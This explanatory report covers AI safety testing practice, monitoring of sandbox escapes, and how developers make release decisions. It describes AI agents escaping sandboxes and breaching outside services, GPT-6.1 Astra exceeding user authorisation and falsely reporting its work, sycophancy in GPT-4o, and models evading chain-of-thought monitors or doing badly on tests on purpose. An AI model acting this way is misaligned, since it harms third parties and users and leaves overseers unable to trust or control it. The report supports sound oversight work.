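Anthropic now asks outside partners to follow a set of rules when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and it follows the same rules itself. By default, the test runs in a sandbox with no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model. The tester checks this before every evaluation. The model under test also tries to break out of the sandbox beforehand, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This attempt is closely supervised and ideally takes place inside a second sandbox.

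Testers also have to confirm that every task has a solution, state which targets and actions are permitted, and phrase limits as instructions. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". The second sentence becomes false if somebody misconfigures the sandbox, and the model may then be less likely to treat the rest of what it sees as real. AISI now requires its teams to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

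If a task needs websites or other outside services, testers can simulate them, as Anthropic does in Siren and OpenAI does with simulated tools. If a simulated maintainer accepts malicious code, no real software is damaged.

### Watching and stopping a run

Anthropic has built a classifier that flags attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now monitors all evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

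Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also reports that OpenAI aims to issue the alert itself within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Agents could therefore have an hour before anyone stops them, even if everyone meets the targets. In July, more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message.

OpenAI also replayed the July incident with its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. This is weak evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this one. An unplanned case in September is more informative. A model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began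 reviewing the alert three minutes later. The sandbox had failed again, but this time staff could investigate while the run was still going.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that review chains of thought after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the same behaviour. Anthropic requires its partners to monitor actions and network traffic as well as reasoning, and a record of network traffic doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its actions.

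Somebody also needs the authority to act on an alert. OpenAI has revised its incident plan to specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Evaluators should rehearse a shutdown by raising a false alarm during a harmless run and timing how long the last agent takes to stop. A rehearsal can reveal agents that keep working on other machines after staff believe they have ended the test.

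Stopping the run doesn't help people whose systems or data the model has already reached, so evaluators also have to notify them. Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, about the incident. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and inform the users the agent had contacted. The Decoder reports that METR also wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

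### What the precautions cost

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. In August the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and many other training and evaluation jobs had to wait for safer environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have critical cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic also suspended cyber evaluations by outside testers and briefly stopped its own. When testing pauses, a developer has to either delay the release or release the model with less evidence about it.

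Safer tests may also be less realistic. A model tested without internet access may perform worse than it would for an attacker who gives it access. If a monitor ends every run in which the model probes its surroundings, testers can't see how far it would have gone. If a test forbids leaving the sandbox, testers learn whether the model obeys that rule, but little about how it would behave for a user who didn't think to give it. One compromise is to use simulated networks for most runs and allow live access only for a few, watched by a person who can stop them immediately.

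### Testers, outputs and users' conversations

Red-teamers may spend days reading abuse, threats and encouragement to suicide. The crowdworkers Ganguli and colleagues recruited had to read such material to do their job. Employers can reduce the strain by warning people beforehand, letting them decline particular subjects without losing pay, limiting their hours and offering counselling. Automated graders can also sort the outputs first, so that fewer people have to read the worst ones.

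A successful test for weapons knowledge can produce text that would help someone build a weapon, so the developer needs to restrict access to it and record who has seen it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's contractors worked without the company's biological weapons filters for eleven months, and that logging was off too, which would make it difficult to find out what anyone had obtained.

Using real conversations makes tests more realistic, but it can expose the people who wrote them. Removing names may not be enough. A man who asks about chest tightness might also mention his town, his job and the race he is training for, and a colleague could recognise him. Developers can limit this risk by removing identifying details, as OpenAI did for deployment simulation. They can also restrict who reads the chats and publish only overall rates. They need to record which tests contain each user's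 conversations, because a chat copied into a regression suite could remain there for years after the user deletes the original.

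## How is the evidence turned into a decision to release?

At the end of testing, a developer may have hundreds of results, some of them contradictory. The developer can release the model, repair it, restrict who can use it, or drop it. A release rule is a written plan for choosing among these options based on the evidence. Ideally, the developer finishes it before anyone sees the results.

### What a release rule has to settle

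The rule first separates the tests that can block a release from those that only inform it. OpenAI said in May 2025 that its blocking evaluations had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It also measured how often models invented facts or deceived people, but it used those results mainly to track progress, so a candidate could have got worse on both and still been released.

Each blocking test then needs a threshold. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each one, and being ready to pause if those safeguards aren't in place. A threshold chosen later is easy to loosen, like a tolerance in a regression suite. If the team finds after testing that the test was faulty, it should correct the questions and rerun the test on both versions of the model rather than lower the threshold,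 which would hide the problem.

Some thresholds have exceptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may, under certain conditions, adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The argument for this is that holding a model back protects people less once another developer's model exposes them to the same danger. But every developer can use that argument, and if they all did, requirements would fall to the level of the least careful company.

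Developers also need a rule for inconclusive results. In February 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the company was less confident in the result because it hadn't managed to draw out the model's full ability, and that it had no alternative test. He would assume that future models have this ability, since a model that wanted to deceive its testers would have a reason to do badly on the test. An inconclusive test counts as a failure if the developer must show that the model is safe, but as a pass if critics must show that it is dangerous. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts during tests puts the burden on showing that the model is safe.

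Tests of the same ability can also disagree. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below GPT-6 Astra on some tasks. According to Mowshowitz, two outside groups got different results: Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. He suspects that the model did worse in some tests because it recognised them, though the tests may have measured different skills. OpenAI still treated the model as having "High" biological capabilities, a category that requires safeguards before release. Averaging these results would make little sense, because a failure may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly, so the highest credible result should usually count for a dangerous ability. The lowest credible result should count for a protection, such as resistance to jailbreaks.

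### Why an average is a bad rule

The simplest way to combine many results is to give each a weight and add them up. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Weight | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much users like the style | 0.5 | 70 | 82 |
| Accuracy on general questions | 0.3 | 85 | 86 |
| Recommends prompt care for urgent symptoms | 0.2 | 95 | 80 |
| Weighted average | | 79.5 | 82.8 |

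The new version scores more than three points higher, but it fails to recommend prompt care in 20% of urgent cases, up from 5% in the old version. The improved style does nothing for the man with chest tightness. Giving the medical test a weight above about 34% would put the new version's score below the old one's, but whatever the weights, a candidate with a large enough gain in style could still make up the difference.

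A blocking rule prevents this trade. The developer sets a minimum for each critical measure, rejects any candidate that falls below any of them, and uses an average only to choose among the rest. However, false alarms in a large suite can then block sound candidates. With 20 blocking tests and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, 64% of sound models would fail at least one if the errors were independent. Developers therefore need to keep the list short and retest failures.

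### When ten passes count as one

Passing many tests looks like strong evidence, but tests that share prompts or graders tend to miss the same faults. Let $b$ be the share of faults that none of the tests can detect, and $m$ the chance that a single test misses any other fault. A faulty model then passes all $k$ tests with probability

$$b + (1-b)\,m^k$$

which never falls below $b$, however many tests the developer adds.

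With $b$ at 0.3 and $m$ at 0.5, a faulty model passes one test 65% of the time. If someone starts out 50% confident that a model is sound, and sound models always pass, one pass should raise that confidence to 61%. Ten passes should raise it to 77%, and a thousand more passes on the same kind of test would add almost nothing. Someone who wrongly treated the ten tests as independent would be 99% confident after ten passes.

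An eleventh test that uses a different kind of grader or checks for a different kind of fault can therefore be more useful than the previous nine. Developers can look for shared blind spots by planting a fault and recording which tests detect it. If the tests all miss it or all catch it, together they probably provide little more evidence than one test would.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

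OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, memory of past chats and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Testing each change alone could not reveal this. For example, three changes might each make a model more flattering by too little to notice, but together make it obviously more flattering.

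The finished candidate did well in the offline tests, and the small group of users in the A/B trial liked it. But some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet produced tests for the release process.

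OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because a few testers had misgivings about it. It released the model, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from early use that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, and did so over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

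The favourable results were weaker evidence than they seemed because thumbs ratings were among both the signals used to train the model and the measures used in the A/B trial. The trial therefore partly tested whether the model had learned what it was trained to do with the new reward. The testers' unease was vague, but it didn't depend on those ratings.

A vague remark is still a poor reason to cancel a launch, since experienced testers probably find something odd about every new model. The company would have done better to turn the remark into a test. The testers could have spent a day collecting the conversations that bothered them, and other staff could have compared the old and new versions on similar prompts without knowing which was which. If the new version had praised bad plans far more often, the company would have had numbers to weigh against the A/B trial results.

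OpenAI then changed its rules:

- The company has to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch.
- Invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality faults can now block a release. They can do so on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even if the A/B trial looks good.
- Spot checks by experts carry more weight in the final decision.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
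- Some launches get an extra "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try the model and give direct feedback.
- Release notes describe known limitations, even for small updates.

These rules address the causes OpenAI identified, but they don't specify how many testers must object, or how strongly, to block a launch. The decision therefore still depends on how willing managers are to listen to them.

### What an A/B trial can and cannot show

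In an A/B trial, the developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version. This makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference in their behaviour beyond what chance would produce comes from the model.

The number of ratings needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size $\delta$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the usual share of positive ratings. With $p$ at 80%, detecting a one-point change takes about 26,000 ratings per group, which is easy for a large service.

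Rare harms are much harder to detect from user ratings. If an update gave dangerous reassurance to one extra user in 10,000, and every one of those users responded with a thumbs-down, the share of positive ratings would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. Detecting that would take about 256 million ratings per group. In practice, many of those users would be grateful for the reassurance, so the share of positive ratings would rise instead. A test with a thousand urgent-symptom cases, graded by doctors, could detect a serious decline in the model's advice without exposing any users to it.

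Trials are also short. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. This should help with flattery that people eventually tire of, but not with flattery they continue to enjoy, or when users never learn that the advice they got was bad.

The method is more useful when the developer measures something other than approval. The same graders can check a random sample of conversations from both groups for sycophancy, invented facts or missed emergencies. The trial then fairly compares how often the two versions show these faults, within the limits of the graders' accuracy.

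### Releasing in stages

Most large developers release a new model in stages, first to employees, then perhaps to volunteers or selected customers, then to a small share of ordinary users, and finally to everyone. At each stage the developer monitors the model and can stop or go back.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way in June 2026, with a limited preview lasting several weeks. It described the preview as partly a test of whether its safeguards restrained misuse while still letting legitimate users work normally. Access can also differ by purpose. At the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to offer a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small group it had approved separately.

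The main advantage of releasing in stages is that a fault reaches fewer people at first. If a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, a release to all of 500 million users would harm about 5,000 people in the first week, and a release to 1% of them would harm about 50. This helps only if someone notices the harm to those 50. OpenAI ran a small trial of GPT-4o, then widened the release because the trial measured the wrong thing. Each stage also has to last long enough for the fault to develop. Two days of use can reveal broken formatting, but a user may take weeks to become emotionally dependent on a model.

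To be able to return to the previous version, the developer has to keep it ready to run, decide in advance which signals trigger a return, and give someone the authority to order it. Changing the standing instructions is usually faster than replacing the model, as OpenAI found that April, but may not fix the problem completely.

Delays often arise before anyone gives the order to stop a model. When an OpenAI model in training reached the internet on 20 September 2026, the company's monitor quickly flagged it, but staff didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI has since described a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. That is a large improvement in carrying out the command, but the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide.

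Restoring an old model changes only future outputs. It doesn't help a man who trusted a reassuring answer and had a heart attack the next day. A developer also can't take back instructions for making a weapon, restore data that an agent deleted without a backup, or recall copies of a model whose weights it has published. Monitoring after release is a poor substitute for catching faults like these in testing, so their release thresholds should be strict.

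### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, it announced that it had dropped the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It was more deceptive than its predecessor. Mint adds that it used outside tools when this was unsafe.

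The model had improved in other ways, and was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. In Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding laziness "even when it hits friction". For example, an agent that lacks a password can stop and ask for it, or use one it finds in somebody else's files. A test that counts finished tasks rewards the second choice. If OpenAI had averaged task completion with obedience to limits, the gain in completion could have hidden the loss in obedience.

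Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but it has no veto because company leaders can approve or reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions. Jain explained the GPT-6.1 decision in public, but press accounts don't name the person or committee that made it.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that no company should be making it. Developers earn more by having the best model on the market, and when OpenAI delayed, some of its users promised to switch to Anthropic. A competitor might release a similar model anyway. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough. OpenAI's decision is some evidence that companies don't always give in to commercial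 pressure, but it is one case, and outsiders can't see how many borderline models a company has approved.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that, after dropping the release, OpenAI would still use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the faults and reward the correct behaviour in training.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz quotes its finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI had faulted GPT-6.1 Astra for how it reported its work, and the two released models still had a related fault to some degree.

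Readers can't judge how serious that is, because those passages compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra and not with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI rejected. GPT-6.2 Astra could be far more honest than the rejected model or only slightly more so. If OpenAI published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores and the threshold it missed, readers could see whether the company had improved the model or lowered the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, but those scores are weaker evidence than before, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

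### Reviews at each stage, and safety cases

If a model can do damage inside the company, deciding only at public release is too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and external release, and requires a safety review before each new stage.

OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research, when it knows least about how the model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. Employees can later give a model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training, limits built into the surrounding system and live monitoring. Reviewers assess whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. OpenAI writes that its determinations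 "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which does not commit it to showing the group every one.

OpenAI also now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases. Unlike a test report, which lists findings, a safety case must also include the reasons those findings are enough, so a reviewer can challenge a particular step.

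An outside assessment at OpenAI has a similar structure. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is examining four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Thorough evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
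4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Much of the argument depends on the fourth claim, because finding no sign of subversion in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence if the model can hide its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, and this is evidence against more than one step of the argument.

Breaking an argument into steps can also reveal how uncertain it is. If the conclusion needs all four claims, and each is 90% likely, the chance that all four are true is between 60% and 90%, depending on how the errors are related. A reader who saw only four statements of high confidence might not realise this.

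OpenAI doesn't claim to have reached the standard of older industries. In September, it called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI models are harder to analyse because new behaviour emerges as they become more capable, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines it published then covered only reinforcement learning, but they included a useful blocking rule. They advised developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set a level at which this stops the process. Such a rule would catch a model whose good test results are no longer good evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

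### How much do developers rely on impressions?

Even a detailed framework leaves room for judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had crossed the threshold for "High" ability to help improve AI systems after running five tests, which included finding out why research experiments had failed and speeding up the training of a small model. Mowshowitz thought the tests gave an incomplete picture but were good enough when combined with the general experience of people using the model inside the company.

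Such experience is evidence, and the GPT-4o testers' unease deserved more weight than it got. But outsiders can't check an impression, and the people who form it usually want the project to succeed. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4.6 in February, but warned that the company's process was breaking down and might not lead to the right decision on a later model. Developers could reduce these problems by having staff write down their judgements separately, with reasons, before they discuss them or learn the launch date.

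Deadlines add pressure to the release decision. In 2024, OpenAI employees said the company had planned GPT-4o's launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch (Windows Central, *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*). A spokesperson said that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but that the company "didn't cut corners". A member of the team that assesses severe risks also said OpenAI had met its obligations, but conceded that the schedule was tight and not the best way to do it.

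The following April, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed a Financial Times report that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3. A former employee also criticised the practice of testing an intermediate version and releasing a later one. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said automation had allowed a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and the company said the versions it tested were nearly identical to the final ones. Automation can save months of repetitive work, but it saves less time on tests that need a biologist to judge each answer. A developer can verify that the versions are nearly identical by rerunning the critical tests on the final one.

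### Outside judgement

Outside reviewers have no stake in the launch, but for a long time they saw only what the developer chose to show them. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, METR had only the report itself. The reviewers could not search for information that nobody had mentioned in either case, so a company determined to mislead them could have selected its material to do so.

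Embedded evaluators work inside the company, which should make selective disclosure harder. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers of access for other evaluators. Those in the lowest, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI differ considerably:

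| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI has to be told before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
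| Disputes | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but argues that it doesn't fulfil Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

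Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and that employees are the ones who can tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. Reading private messages would also affect staff who never agreed to it, and might lead them to discuss problems elsewhere. But a warning like the one from the GPT-4o testers is more likely to appear in an informal message than in an evaluation report.

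One of the four assignments directly concerns shared blind spots. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations to find what they are missing. However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given its evaluators the power to stop a release. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to a public authority that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. An evaluator who finds a serious fault can only report it and hope that the company, its customers or a government responds.

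### What the law requires

Few laws require a particular test before release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but can largely choose their own tests. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May describing how its practices match both laws. Both laws focus on severe, large-scale risks, so they probably would not have required the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked in April 2025.

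Other commitments in the United States are voluntary, including the agreements under which government institutes test models before release and the White House accord, signed in September 2026, in which companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. State officials have sought stronger measures in court. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls the company's loss of control of its models, and Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.
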